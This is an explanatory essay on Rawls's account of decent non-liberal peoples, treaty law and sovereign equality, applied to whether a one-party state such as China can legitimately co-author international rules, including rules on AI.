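# Toleration of decent non-liberal societies and their standing to make international rules, including rules on AI

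## What does it mean for a non-democratic state to co-author an international rule?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of artificial intelligence and to open a communication channel for AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a dispatch from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Voters can remove the US government, but China is a one-party state, meaning that a single party holds power by law or in fact and no election can displace it.

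Democracies routinely make treaties with monarchies, military regimes and communist governments on nuclear weapons, trade, aviation and disease. People disagree about whether these treaties are rules that are just and that each side owes it to the other to keep, or truces that last only while neither side can do better. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) argued in his book *The Law of Peoples* (1999) that liberal democracies should accept some non-democratic societies, which he called decent, as equal members of a just international order. His critics think this concedes too much to rulers and too little to the individuals under them. The dispute now has practical importance for AI, because the two countries that lead the technology disagree about who may hold power and how.

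### Basic terms

Sellers (2000), in a hostile review of Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* that shares the book's title, says that a state in ordinary usage is the independent government of a definite territory and population, whose independence other governments recognise. Rawls preferred to write about peoples, by which he meant societies with a common government, shared sympathies and a moral character. He contrasted a people with a state moved only by power and interest. In everyday speech, the difference between a state and its people is the difference between rulers and ruled. Sellers complains that Rawls makes it a difference between governments that respect other governments and those that do not.

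"Liberal" and "democratic" also mean different things. A society is democratic if its adult members choose and remove their rulers in competitive elections. It is liberal if its members have equal basic rights, such as freedom of speech and conscience, which rulers may not override. The two usually occur together, but not always. An elected government can jail its critics, and British Hong Kong in the 1980s had independent courts and a lively press under a governor whom London appointed. Rawls's argument concerns societies that are not liberal, whereas arguments about China usually concern both properties.

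A law is just if it treats people as it ought to, and legitimate if whoever made it had the right to decide. A fairly elected parliament may pass a tax that falls too heavily on the poor. The tax is unjust but legitimate, so citizens have reason to pay it while they campaign against it. A usurper may decree a just tax, but it is illegitimate because the usurper had no right to impose it. (Political scientists also use "legitimacy" to mean that a population accepts its rulers. A government can be legitimate in that sense without having the right to rule.) The same distinction applies to international rules. A limit on dangerous AI systems could be wise and fair even if one of the governments that wrote it had no right to speak for anybody.

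Most international rules rest on state consent, so a state must do what it has agreed to do. This idea is modeled on a contract between two persons. Sellers traces the analogy to the seventeenth century, when lawyers took principles already worked out for individuals and applied them to nations. Emmerich de Vattel, whose 1758 treatise became a standard work, admitted that states and persons are not the same. The analogy's weak point is that a minister who signs a treaty commits millions of people who did not sign it, while a person who signs a contract commits only himself.

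The cosmopolitan view holds that individuals, not states or peoples, are the ultimate units of moral concern in international justice, and that governments matter only for what they do to and for individuals. Rawls chose to start from whole societies instead. In the same journal issue as Sellers, Harry Gould defended that choice, arguing that a theorist who starts from individuals ends up ruling out every society that is not liberal, and so declares a whole segment of the world morally illegitimate. A cosmopolitan can accept that verdict on those governments and still favour treaties with them. Cosmopolitans give the other government's signature no moral weight of its own and judge a treaty by how it affects the people who must live under it.

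### What international law requires of a treaty partner

International law allows every state to make treaties, whether or not it is democratic. The rules on how states make, interpret and end treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. China joined it in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, and accepts much of its content as customary law, meaning rules that bind states because states generally follow them and regard them as law. Article 6 reads in full: "Every State possesses capacity to conclude treaties." The commentary *Article 6. Capacity of States to conclude treaties* (Dörr and Schmalenbach, 2012) describes the article's purpose as protecting that capacity against any attempt to limit it. An earlier private codification, the Harvard Draft, had added that a state's capacity to enter into certain treaties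 may be limited, but the Vienna Convention has no such qualification.

The rest of the Convention follows the same line. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers represent their state by virtue of office (Article 7), however they came to hold it. Once a treaty is in force the parties must perform it in good faith (Article 26), and none of them may plead its own domestic law as an excuse (Article 27). A treaty can be invalid, but under Article 42 only on grounds that the Convention recognises:

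- a manifest breach of a fundamental domestic rule about who may conclude treaties, or a representative's disregard of a limit that the other side had been told about;
- error, fraud, or the bribery of a representative;
- coercion of a representative, or the unlawful threat or use of force against the state;
- conflict with a peremptory norm, a rule such as the ban on genocide from which no agreement can release anyone.

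The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not include a lack of elections among its grounds for invalidating a treaty. Every ground that could void a treaty with a one-party state could also void one between two democracies. The drafters were aware that states have different political systems, since in the preamble they commend cooperation among nations "whatever their constitutional and social systems".

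The Convention also has a term close to "co-author": a "negotiating state" is one that took part in drawing up and adopting the text. By default, Article 9 requires all of these states to consent to the text's adoption, or two thirds of them at a large conference. A state that accedes later takes on the same duties without having helped write the text. Two states that write a rule together cannot impose it on others, because under Article 34 a treaty creates no obligations for a third state without its consent.

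Membership of the United Nations follows a similar principle. Article 2(1) of the Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. Article 4 opens membership to peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that existing members may not add conditions when they vote on an applicant. "Peace-loving" is the only word in Article 4 about a state's character, and it concerns conduct abroad. Stalin's Soviet Union was a founding member with a permanent seat on the Security Council, and the People's Republic of China has held China's seat since 1971.

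Under the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970), states have equal rights and duties whatever their economic, social or political differences. Each may choose its own political system without interference, and all have a duty to cooperate regardless of those differences. This equality is strictly legal. During the drafting, developing countries tried and failed to add something about economic inequality.

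In *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that a state does not break customary international law by adopting a particular ideology, however one describes its regime. The opposite view, the court said, would "make nonsense of the fundamental principle of State sovereignty". Nicaragua had sued the United States for mining its ports and for arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing Sandinista government. The US Congress had found in 1985 that the Sandinistas had broken promises about democracy and taken "significant steps towards establishing a totalitarian Communist dictatorship". The court held that none of this could legally justify what the United States had done. Because the court was applying customary law, the point about ideology does not depend on which treaties a state has signed.

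The judgment is narrower than people sometimes think. A state's freedom to choose its system includes the freedom to limit that choice by agreement, and the Court saw no obstacle to a binding promise to hold free elections. It found only that Nicaragua had made no such promise, because the new government's plan for elections was a political pledge, not a legal one. The judges accepted that Nicaragua could not violate human rights with impunity, but held that monitoring should take place under the human rights treaties and that force is not a proper way to secure respect for rights. Above all, the case was about intervention. A rule against attacking a government for its ideology does not oblige any state to sign a treaty with it, and a democracy may still legally refuse a treaty partner because it dislikes how that partner governs.

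Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) requires every state to have a republican constitution, meaning representative government with separate legislative and executive powers. One reason he gave is that citizens who bear the burdens of a war will hesitate to start one. But the essay also forbids any state to interfere by force in the constitution and government of another. Kant proposed a federation of "free states" as well, and his readers still disagree about whether "free" means republican or merely independent. If it means independent, republics may make common rules with despots.

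### Four questions and a practical fifth

To call a one-party state a "legitimate co-author" of a rule is to answer several questions in one breath:

1. Is the agreement legally valid?
2. Does the other state have standing as an equal maker of rules?
3. Can its government morally commit the people it rules?
4. Does a democracy do wrong by signing?

It is largely settled law that a state's form of government does not affect whether its treaties are valid. It can be uncertain whether the parties meant to create a legal duty, because the Vienna Convention covers only written agreements governed by international law, and much diplomacy does not produce such agreements. The American side announced the September 2026 understanding with China in a White House fact sheet, as Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), but a plan to talk is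 not yet a rule. A treaty can also be legally valid and still disgraceful. For example, if a democracy contracts to supply a dictator with equipment for tracking dissidents, the contract may well bind both.

Standing is the moral counterpart of sovereign equality, the legal status that international law gives every state. A state with standing has a claim to share in writing the rule. The other states owe it reasons that it could accept, and it may complain as a wronged party when one of them breaks the terms. Rawls gave standing only to liberal and decent peoples. Sellers would give it to fewer still. He writes that authoritarian governments "do not deserve an equal voice", although the people they rule do, and he suggests that some imaginary representative might have to speak for those people. He also notes an awkward precedent for Rawls's idea in the Statute of the International Court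 of Justice, which still refers to principles that "civilized nations" recognise. Rawls's category of decency similarly determines whose views count. The dispute is over whether a state's standing depends only on how it treats other states or also on how it treats its own population. Standing may also vary with the subject. A government that imprisons journalists could be a proper partner in writing rules on reactor accidents, but plainly not in writing rules on the press.

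Whether a government can commit the people it rules depends on authorisation, which is whatever gives it the moral right to act in their name. A company's directors can bind the shareholders because the shareholders appointed them under known rules, but nobody appointed an unelected government in that way. Sellers therefore holds that authoritarian governments have no legitimate authority to consent for their subjects, and that the word "peoples" gives a "spurious impression of consent". Elections may not be the only source of authorisation, and even an elected government binds citizens who voted against it and children who could not vote. The question matters because a treaty legally outlives the government that signed it. Citizens who had thrown off their rulers could object on moral grounds that they never agreed to the limits those rulers accepted.

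The strength of that complaint would depend on what the treaty contains. Some duties bind a state whether or not it signs; in law, Article 43 of the Vienna Convention preserves any obligation that a state would have independently of the treaty. A duty not to build a system likely to kill large numbers of foreigners looks like one of these, and a new government could hardly escape it by arguing that its predecessor lacked a mandate. But reasonable negotiators could have chosen a different exact ceiling on computing power, or a different division of permitted research between two countries, so the force of such terms depends much more on someone with authority having agreed to them.

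A democracy that co-authors a rule with a non-democratic government might itself do wrong. It might wrong the other country's population by strengthening those who oppress them, or by treating a ruler as their spokesman when they have no say. It might also wrong its own citizens by trading away something they value. The other government's failings alone do not establish either wrong. A democracy that exchanges prisoners with a military junta deals with a government that may have neither standing nor authorisation, yet few would call the exchange wrong. And two democracies without such failings can do wrong by agreeing to ship toxic waste to a third country. Sellers, who wants authoritarian governments stigmatised, allows that prudence may require others to put up with them. His objection to Rawls is therefore to granting them respect and an equal voice, not to every deal with them.

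A fifth, practical question is whether the other side will keep the agreement. Good character does not guarantee that it will. A well-meaning government may lose an election or fail to get a treaty through its legislature, while a brutal one may keep an agreement for decades because it benefits from it. Rawls calls an arrangement a modus vivendi if it holds only while the balance of power and interest favours it. Sellers says that the version in which governments leave each other free to exploit their subjects "has no rational connection with either law or justice". He is right about justice but less obviously right about law, since the Vienna Convention sets no test of motive and lets a party suspend or end a two-party treaty after a material breach by the other (Article 60). For limits on AI, that remedy could come too late if the breach consists of building the system that the treaty was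 meant to prevent. Reliability is then also a moral question, because a democracy that restricts itself while expecting the other side to cheat may be wronging the citizens it is supposed to protect.

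## What makes a non-liberal society decent?

In *The Law of Peoples*, Rawls counts some societies that do not elect their rulers as equal members of the Society of Peoples. He therefore needed a test that would admit some non-liberal societies but exclude tyrannies. He began by classifying societies by how they behave abroad, how they treat their own people and whether those people have any say in government.

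### Five types of society

In Rawls's account (pp. 23–25), a liberal people has a reasonably just constitutional democracy, whose government it controls through elections. Its moral character means that it offers other peoples fair terms of cooperation and keeps them when assured that the others will too. A decent people does not treat its members as free and equal citizens, but it is peaceful, secures their human rights, and gives them a substantial role in political decisions, for instance through groups that represent them. Rawls calls liberal and decent peoples "well-ordered" (p. 4), and only they belong to his Society of Peoples.

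A benevolent absolutism falls just short of decency. It is peaceful and honours human rights (p. 92), or at least most of them (p. 63), but its rulers give nobody else a meaningful part in political decisions. Suppose a hereditary monarch keeps the peace with his neighbours, runs honest courts, feeds the poor and persecutes no religion, but consults nobody about political decisions. Rawls would not count this monarch's country as well-ordered, but he would let it defend itself against invasion, as he would any society that is not aggressive and respects human rights.

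Outlaw states refuse to comply with the principles that well-ordered peoples share. Usually, their governments regard their own advantage as reason enough for war (p. 90). Rawls's examples are Spain, France and the Habsburgs in early modern Europe and, more recently, Germany (pp. 105–106). These were among the best organised and most economically advanced states of their time, so an outlaw state need not be failed or backward. Rawls also counts as outlaws states that do not attack others but violate the human rights of some of their minorities as a matter of policy (p. 90, footnote).

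Burdened societies are not aggressive either. They lack the political traditions, the skills and often the material resources that a well-ordered society needs (p. 106). They cannot easily do better, whereas a peaceful outlaw state has chosen its policy. This difference matters because well-ordered peoples owe a burdened society help until it can manage its own affairs, but may impose sanctions on an outlaw state and, in grave cases, intervene by force. A real country can be both poor and cruel, and Rawls admits that his scheme simplifies a great deal (p. 83).

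### The eight principles

Rawls argues that liberal and decent peoples would agree to the same principles for dealing with one another. In condensed form (p. 37), they are:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and other commitments.
3. Peoples are equal, and each is a party to any agreement that binds it.
4. Peoples do not intervene in each other's affairs.
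5. Peoples may go to war in self-defence but not for other reasons.
6. Peoples honour human rights.
7. Peoples observe limits on how they fight.
8. Peoples help others whose conditions prevent them from having a just or decent government.

Rawls took these principles largely from the history of international law (p. 41), and the second, on keeping treaties, closely resembles the Vienna Convention's rule that parties must perform a treaty in good faith. He adds that a people is motivated to keep the terms it has proposed even when it could profit by breaking them (p. 35), whereas a state in his sense, moved only by power and interest, would then break them.

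The third principle is the closest the book comes to a rule about co-authorship. A people is bound by an agreement because it helped make it, not because stronger peoples wrote and announced it. Larger peoples may still contribute more to a common institution and get more out of it, so long as the arrangement starts from equality and serves purposes they all share (pp. 41–43).

International law gives sovereign equality to every state, whereas Rawls framed his principles for well-ordered peoples (p. 86). Some of the protections are also conditional. The fourth principle, for example, does not protect a government from intervention if it commits grave human rights violations (pp. 37–38). A non-liberal society can therefore claim equal standing under these principles only if it is decent.

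### The two criteria

Rawls lists and explains the criteria for decency, then leaves readers to judge whether a society that meets them deserves acceptance. He conjectures that most reasonable citizens of a liberal society, though not all, will think it does (p. 67). He has no definition of decency from which the criteria follow, so a reader who still finds such a society intolerable has not made a mistake in logic.

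In its conduct abroad, a decent society must have no aggressive aims and must pursue its legitimate ends through diplomacy, trade and other peaceful means (p. 64). It may have an official religion or philosophy and want other societies to share it, but it must respect their political order, including their people's religious and civil liberties. The leading European powers of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, which fought wars over religion, were not decent by this standard.

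The domestic criterion concerns the legal system and has three parts (pp. 65–67). The law must secure human rights for every member of the people. It must also impose real moral duties on everyone in the territory, rather than commands that people obey out of fear. And the judges and other officials who run the system must believe, sincerely and not unreasonably, that a common good idea of justice guides it. By this Rawls means one that takes account of what the society sees as the fundamental interests of everyone in it.

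Rawls adapted the parts about duties and officials from the legal philosopher Philip Soper. Soper held that a system of orders that merely coerces people is not law. Rawls claims only that such a system is not decent, because he did not want to deny that the American South had a legal system before the Civil War (p. 66). A slave has no reason to regard the master's orders as duties, so a slave society runs on force, which Rawls does not count as cooperation.

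Rawls requires officials to believe, sincerely and reasonably, that the law looks after everyone. This rules out cynical regimes, whose judges know that the law serves a clique but say otherwise in public. It also rules out fanatical regimes, whose judges may be sincere, because nobody can reasonably believe that the law looks after everyone while it systematically violates some people's human rights. Sincerity is hard to observe from outside, so officials must show evidence of it by being willing to defend the law's demands publicly in the courts.

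### The short list of human rights

The human rights that Rawls names on page 65 are these:

- life, which includes the means of subsistence as well as physical security;
- liberty, which means freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
- personal property;
- formal equality, meaning that the law treats similar cases similarly.

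He later adds the security of ethnic groups from mass murder and genocide (p. 79). Ranjoo Seodu Herr (2022), in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights*, defends this list against liberal theorists who have attacked it as "ultraminimalist". The list does include an economic right. Rawls agreed with the political theorists Henry Shue and R. J. Vincent that subsistence includes a minimum of economic security, since people without it cannot make sensible use of their other liberties. In his view, a government that allows preventable starvation shows a lack of concern for human rights (p. 109).

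The omissions are easiest to see against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. In a footnote on page 80, Rawls accepts Articles 3 to 18 as "human rights proper", subject to some questions of interpretation. He treats Article 1, under which all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, as a statement of liberal aspirations. He sets aside the rights to social security and to equal pay for equal work because they seem to presuppose particular kinds of institutions. His list also omits Articles 19 to 21, which cover freedom of opinion and expression, peaceful assembly and association, and taking part in government. Zheng Shang (2021), in *The Two Faces of Decent Peoples*, reads the omission of free expression and assembly as deliberate, and cites other scholars who read Rawls the same way.

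Rawls's proviso about interpretation is broad, because Articles 3 to 18 go well beyond the rights he names on page 65. Article 16 gives men and women equal rights in marriage, and Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion. Yet Rawls says liberty of conscience in a decent society need not be equal. One religion may dominate the government and keep certain positions for its own followers, as long as nobody persecutes the other religions or stops their members from practising in peace (pp. 65, 74). Partly because of this inequality, he requires a decent society to allow emigration and help those who want to leave.

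Rawls defends the list by arguing that no system of social cooperation can exist without these rights (p. 68). He avoids any claim about human nature or about people's equal worth before God, since many decent peoples might reject such claims as Western. People in a liberal society hold the rights as citizens, while those in a decent one may hold them as members of groups, who need them to carry out their duties.

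Rawls assigns human rights three roles (p. 80). A society must fulfil these rights for its institutions to count as decent. If it does fulfil them, other peoples have no justification for forceful intervention, which for Rawls includes diplomatic and economic sanctions as well as military force. Human rights also limit how far peoples may differ from one another. The monarch who consults nobody shows that the first two roles differ, since his respect for human rights protects his country from sanctions but does not make it decent. Human rights bind every society, including outlaw states that refuse to recognise them (pp. 80–81).

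### The consultation hierarchy

The monarch's country lacks a procedure through which people can influence decisions. Rawls describes one form of this procedure, a decent consultation hierarchy, which is a system of bodies through which rulers hear from groups before they decide. Everyone belongs to some association, corporation or estate (a recognised social order, such as the clergy or landowners) and takes part in politics as a member of it.

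Rawls borrows a justification for representing people through groups from the German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who objected to direct individual suffrage. On this view, people who vote as separate individuals come to think mainly of their private economic concerns, whereas people who speak for a group consider the broader interests of political life (p. 73). Rawls presents this as an argument that a decent society might believe, without endorsing it himself.

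He gives six guidelines for the procedure (p. 77):

1. The rulers consult all groups.
2. Each member of the people belongs to a group.
3. A body represents each group, and it includes at least some of the group's own members, who know and share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views of every body they have consulted, and officials must explain and justify the decision if called upon.
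5. The decision follows the society's special priorities, such as upholding a religion while respecting those who do not share it.
6. Those priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation, and the fair terms on which each group cooperates are explicit.

These guidelines give groups a right to an answer, but no vote on the final decision or veto over it. The government must take their dissent seriously, and its reply must address the merits of the question (p. 61). Officials may not dismiss dissenters as incompetent or unable to understand, because that would make the regime merely paternalistic. The dissenters do not have to accept the reply. They may protest again if they explain why they are still dissatisfied, and the government then owes them another, fuller reply (p. 72).

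Suppose the rulers close a bay to fishing and the fishermen's association objects. Officials then have to show how the closure serves a common good that includes the fishermen, and they cannot simply answer that the rulers know best. If their reply deals with fish stocks but ignores the families who will lose their winter income, the association can point this out and demand a better one. The rulers may still keep the bay closed, but they have to give their reasons in front of the other groups, and a government with no good reasons may find it easier to change the policy.

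Rawls distinguishes the consultation he requires from consultation for the ruler's own benefit. In a footnote on page 72, he notes that discussions of Islamic political institutions often mention consultation, but that its purpose was often to obtain a commitment of loyalty to the caliph or to find out how strong the opposition was. An authoritarian government can hold many such meetings and still fall short of Rawls's standard, which requires it to answer objections and be open to changing its decisions because of them.

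However, dissent has to stay within the basic framework of the society's common good idea of justice (p. 72), and the guidelines do not name anyone independent of the government to decide whether it does. People also dissent as members of groups, often when a group is choosing its representatives. On Rawls's list, a fisherman who disagrees with his own association has no human right to print a newspaper or found a rival association. His protection comes from the consultation procedure and depends on how well that procedure works.

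Rawls is inconsistent about how the groups get their representatives. The guidelines require only that some representatives belong to the group they speak for, so the rulers could appoint them. But in a summary on page 88, he says "elected bodies" represent the groups. Election is a much more demanding standard, because representatives who owe their seats to the rulers have less reason to press an unwelcome objection.

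Rawls goes beyond the third guideline for people who have suffered oppression. He suggests that most of their representatives should come from among those whose rights were violated (p. 75). Later he says without qualification that most members of any group representing women's fundamental interests must be women (p. 110).

### Kazanistan

Rawls illustrates this with an imaginary Muslim people, Kazanistan (pp. 75–78). Its law does not separate religion from the state. Only Muslims may hold the higher political and judicial offices and influence the government's main decisions, including those on foreign affairs. Followers of other religions may practise their faith without fear and, apart from that exclusion, keep most of their civic rights. The government encourages them to maintain their own cultural life and to take part in that of the wider society.

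The minorities of Kazanistan descend from people whom it conquered long ago or allowed to immigrate. They belong to groups whose representative bodies meet in assemblies, where they can object to government policy and the government has to answer. Non-Muslims can also rise to high command in the armed forces. The rulers believe that people naturally want to be loyal to the country of their birth and will be unless it treats them unfairly. In the story, acting on this belief has worked. Kazanistan is peaceful abroad partly because its theologians understand jihad as a spiritual and moral struggle, not a military one.

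Rawls uses the position of women to show how such a society might reform itself. In his example, dissent led to important changes in women's rights and role after the judiciary agreed that the existing norms were incompatible with the society's own common good idea of justice (p. 78). The dissenters held officials to a principle that the officials already professed, so they did not have to persuade anyone to adopt liberalism. The duty to reply matters so much for the same reason. But Rawls covers the episode in one sentence and does not say which norms changed, how long it took, or what would have happened if the judges had disagreed.

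In *Islam, Rawls, and the Disciplinary Limits of Late Twentieth-Century Liberal Philosophy* (2020), Murad Idris examined Rawls's drafts and letters and found that Rawls invented Kazanistan in March 1998, during the final revisions. Idris argues that Rawls built his idealised picture of Islam from a limited set of texts, conversations and political debates. Because Rawls had settled most of his theory by then and designed the example to fit it, Kazanistan can show that the criteria are consistent with each other, but it is not evidence that a government of this kind would behave so well. Rawls makes its success depend on rulers who neither favour the rich nor enjoy power for its own sake (p. 75).

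### What Rawls changed after 1993

Rawls had published a first version of the argument in 1993, in an essay also called "The Law of Peoples". He was never satisfied with it (p. v). He had based the essay on a lecture, and in a letter that Idris quotes, he recalled having "rushed to put something together" for the lecture in about two months.

The essay lists seven principles. It discusses help for poorer societies, but the duty of assistance became a separate principle only in the book. Keeping treaties is fifth on the essay's list and second on the book's. Rawls also reworded the principle of equality, so that peoples are parties to the agreements that bind them rather than to "their own agreements".

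The essay describes "well-ordered hierarchical societies" instead of decent peoples. These societies must meet three requirements: they are peaceful, a common-good idea of justice guides their legal system, and they respect basic human rights. Rawls argued in the essay that the second requirement already rules out violations of human rights, but in the book he makes human rights an explicit part of the domestic criterion. In the essay, the government must already give dissenters a conscientious reply. Rawls later added the right to renew the protest, the six guidelines, the example of Kazanistan, and the category of benevolent absolutism.

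Two of the changes weaken what Rawls says about human rights. The book's list of human rights (p. 65) omits freedom of association, which the essay included. The essay also describes respect for human rights as a necessary condition of a regime's legitimacy, while the corresponding passage of the book mentions only the decency of a society's institutions (p. 80). A reader of the book therefore cannot assume that a government has the right to rule merely because Rawls calls it decent.

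### Does any decent people exist?

Rawls does not claim that any decent non-liberal society exists. He says his theory doesn't presuppose actual decent peoples, just as it doesn't presuppose actual constitutional democracies that are reasonably just, and that if the standard is very high, there are none of either (p. 75). He thinks some democracies come closer to the standard than others, and that the case of decent peoples is "even less clear".

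Rawls also allows for other kinds of decent peoples. He describes only those with a consultation hierarchy, but he keeps a second category "in reserve" for societies that have some other structure and still deserve membership (pp. 4, 63). These societies would need something equivalent to the hierarchy (p. 61), but lacking estates and corporations would not by itself disqualify them. Rawls chose not to describe them, so it is uncertain what would count as an equivalent.

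Some writers maintain that only full democratic rights can prevent violations of human rights, and Rawls concedes that they may be right (p. 75). He asks instead whether we can imagine a decent society and whether we should tolerate it if it existed. But he accepts that this question may have no practical importance. If non-liberal hierarchies have historically always, or nearly always, been oppressive and denied human rights, "the case for liberal democracy is made" (p. 79).

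## Why would liberal societies accept decent ones as equals whose agreements bind?

Rawls wants liberal peoples to tolerate decent ones in an unusually strong sense (p. 59). They should refrain from using military, economic or diplomatic pressure to make a decent people change, and also recognise it as an equal member of the Society of Peoples. A decent people can therefore claim a share in making the rules, while a monarch who honours human rights but consults nobody can claim only to be left alone. The claim to a share in making the rules is harder to justify, because a government may leave a neighbour in peace out of prudence without regarding it as an equal.

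### What liberal peoples would choose

Rawls begins with the original position, a thought experiment he introduced in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to find fair principles for a single society. Representatives choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides any fact they could use to favour their own side. Rawls calls the resulting agreements hypothetical (p. 10). The veil excludes reasons that depend on knowing such facts. For example, a minister who supports a fishing rule only because his country has the largest fleet could not support it from behind the veil, because he would not know the fleet's size.

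For relations between peoples, Rawls first brings together only the representatives of liberal peoples (pp. 32–33). They do not know the size of their territory or population, their people's relative strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development. They do know that conditions at home are good enough for constitutional democracy, since they know they represent liberal societies.

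Each representative wants to protect her people's independence, territory, security and free institutions, and the well-being of its citizens (p. 34). Rawls adds an interest in self-respect, which rests on a people's awareness of its history and achievements. A people therefore insists that others recognise it as an equal, and is fully prepared to recognise them as equals too (p. 35).

These interests rule out utilitarianism, the view that the best principle is the one that produces the most total or average benefit. A utilitarian might approve a dam that floods the valleys of a small people but brings cheap electricity to a much larger one. Rawls argues that no people organised by its own government will accept, as a first principle, that another people's gains can outweigh its own hardships (p. 40). An economist might reply that a representative who doesn't know which people she represents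 should take the gamble if the expected gain is large enough. Rawls's representatives refuse because their task is to preserve their society's independence and equality (p. 41), and cheap electricity does not make up for losing those. The result therefore depends as much on the interests Rawls gives the representatives as on the veil of ignorance.

They also reject the old rule that a state may go to war whenever that serves its interests (pp. 41–42), because a liberal people wants nothing it would have to conquer others to get. A representative who does not know whether her economy is large or small will favour trade standards that keep markets free and competitive (p. 43).

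In *A Theory of Justice* the parties compare rival theories of justice, but in *The Law of Peoples* they consider only the eight principles and different ways of interpreting them (pp. 40–42). Critics have asked why the parties have so few options. The philosophers Thomas Pogge and Charles Beitz argue that liberal representatives would want a longer list of human rights and some egalitarian principle for distributing wealth. Decent societies could not honestly accept such terms, so the question of tolerating these societies would never arise.

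Pietro Maffettone, in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, replies that the representatives of liberal peoples already know that their own societies guarantee liberal rights. Writing the same rights into international principles would duplicate those guarantees and open domestic questions to outside supervision, which would reduce these societies' self-determination. This explains why liberal peoples would not need the longer list of rights for themselves, but it does less to explain why they should not want it for people elsewhere, which is a cosmopolitan's main concern.

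### What decent peoples would choose

Rawls then repeats the thought experiment with representatives of decent hierarchical peoples alone (pp. 68–70). Since their societies do not wage aggressive war, the representatives respect other peoples' independence and accept an equal starting position as fair. Their societies' ideas of the common good lead them to protect the human rights, welfare, security and independence of the people they represent. They value trade and accept that peoples should help each other in times of need. They, too, would refuse to accept losses to their own people for the sake of another's gains (p. 60). Rawls concludes that they would adopt the same eight principles.

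This is somewhat circular, because Rawls defines decent peoples as peaceful and respectful of human rights and then finds that they endorse principles requiring both. But he says he considers the decent point of view to assure liberal peoples that their own principles of foreign policy are reasonable from a position that is not liberal (pp. 10, 58). He isn't trying to discover how real governments would vote, and for his purpose it is enough that a society could reject liberalism at home and still have good reasons of its own to accept the principles.

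The two groups deliberate separately, which matters because bargaining with each other might have produced a compromise in which liberals gave up some rights in return for peace. In Rawls's account, liberal peoples choose their principles before decent peoples enter the argument, and then find that decent peoples can accept them unchanged. He puts both in one original position only when they form regional associations or federations (p. 70). He never uses an original position to design a decent society's domestic institutions, because that would assume that its members see themselves as free and equal citizens.

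### Why not press decent societies to become liberal?

Rawls argues that it begs the question to conclude, as many liberals would, that a decent society is always a proper target for some kind of sanction because it fails to treat its members as free and equal (p. 60). A theory of international justice has to settle whether injustice at home justifies pressure from abroad, so nobody may assume the answer at the start. He makes the same objection to cosmopolitans who place all the world's individuals in a single original position (pp. 82–83). The objection removes the presumption in favor of sanctions, but Rawls needs further arguments to show that sanctions are wrong.

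Rawls's main argument is that denying a people respect does harm (pp. 61–62). Being treated as inferior may wound the self-respect of a people and of its individual members. Bitterness on one side and contempt on the other then damage relations. Withholding respect therefore requires a strong reason, and the usual reasons do not apply to a decent society. Rawls also thinks it good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life. He concedes that a world containing decent peoples is not fully just by liberal principles, but he judges mutual respect to be more important. The argument depends on members sharing in their society's honour, but a woman campaigning against an unequal law in Kazanistan might resent foreign governments for honouring her rulers.

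Rawls expects reform to bring her some help. All societies change, and dissent can change a decent one, as it did in Kazanistan. If liberal institutions are better, as he believes, liberals should trust that a society they respect may come to see this for itself (p. 62). He therefore argues that an ideal United Nations should not offer its members incentives to liberalise, and that liberal governments should not pay other peoples to do so. But private citizens may raise money for the purpose, a decent people may ask for a loan to fund its own reforms, and liberals remain free to criticise (pp. 84–85). Rawls says only that respect may speed up reform, and gives no historical evidence that it does. If he is wrong, the argument from respect still stands, but it has to justify waiting much longer for reform.

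Some critics find it inconsistent to treat a society's representatives as equals when that society does not treat its own members equally. Rawls answers with the examples of churches and universities (pp. 69–70). A government may consult the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals on a policy question, although only the Catholic Church is hierarchical. Some universities choose their presidents by consulting recognised groups, while others hold elections in which even undergraduates vote, and it can still be proper to treat all these universities alike.

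The examples show that organisations can be equals without being equal inside. They are a weaker guide to governments, because a Catholic can leave the Church without leaving home, and the state protects her if her bishop imprisons her. No higher authority protects people from a sovereign government in that way. The right to emigrate reduces this difference, but it does not oblige any other country to admit the emigrant. Rawls acknowledges this and compares it with the right to marry, which also depends on another person's consent (p. 74, footnote).

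Rawls calls how peoples treat each other and how they treat their own members "two different things" (p. 83). A people may sincerely hold a non-liberal idea of justice at home and still reasonably ask other societies for equal treatment (p. 70). The two are not completely separate, because the criteria of decency cover conduct at home as well as abroad. But once a people has qualified as an equal, the remaining differences between its institutions and liberal ones do not reduce its standing.

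### Why an agreement binds both sides

A hypothetical agreement is meant to show that liberal and decent peoples all have good reason to accept certain principles, including the principle that peoples keep their treaties. It does not bind anyone, but when a liberal people and a decent one sign a real treaty, each is bound by a principle it already accepts.

The terms must also meet what Rawls calls reciprocity. Whoever proposes them must think it reasonable for the others, as equals, to accept them, and not because the others are dominated, manipulated or under pressure from a weaker position (pp. 14, 57). Suppose Kazanistan and a liberal neighbour agree on how much water each may take from a river they share. If the neighbour had obtained a generous share by threatening to close Kazanistan's only trade route, the agreement would fail this test even though both had signed it.

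Reciprocity also affects how the two governments argue. Rawls expects them to give each other public reasons, which are based on principles they share and not on a religion or philosophy only one of them holds (pp. 55–57). Kazanistan cannot justify a demand for more water by saying that its faith is the true one, nor can its neighbour by saying that it holds elections. Either may point to a drought, its farmers' needs or what both promised. Rawls treats this as a moral duty of officials, not a legal one, and asks ordinary citizens to reject politicians who ignore it.

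The two peoples can keep their word for different underlying reasons, so neither has to convert the other. The liberal people extends to other societies the idea of fair cooperation among equals that it applies to its own citizens. Kazanistan reaches the same principles through its religion and its idea of the common good.

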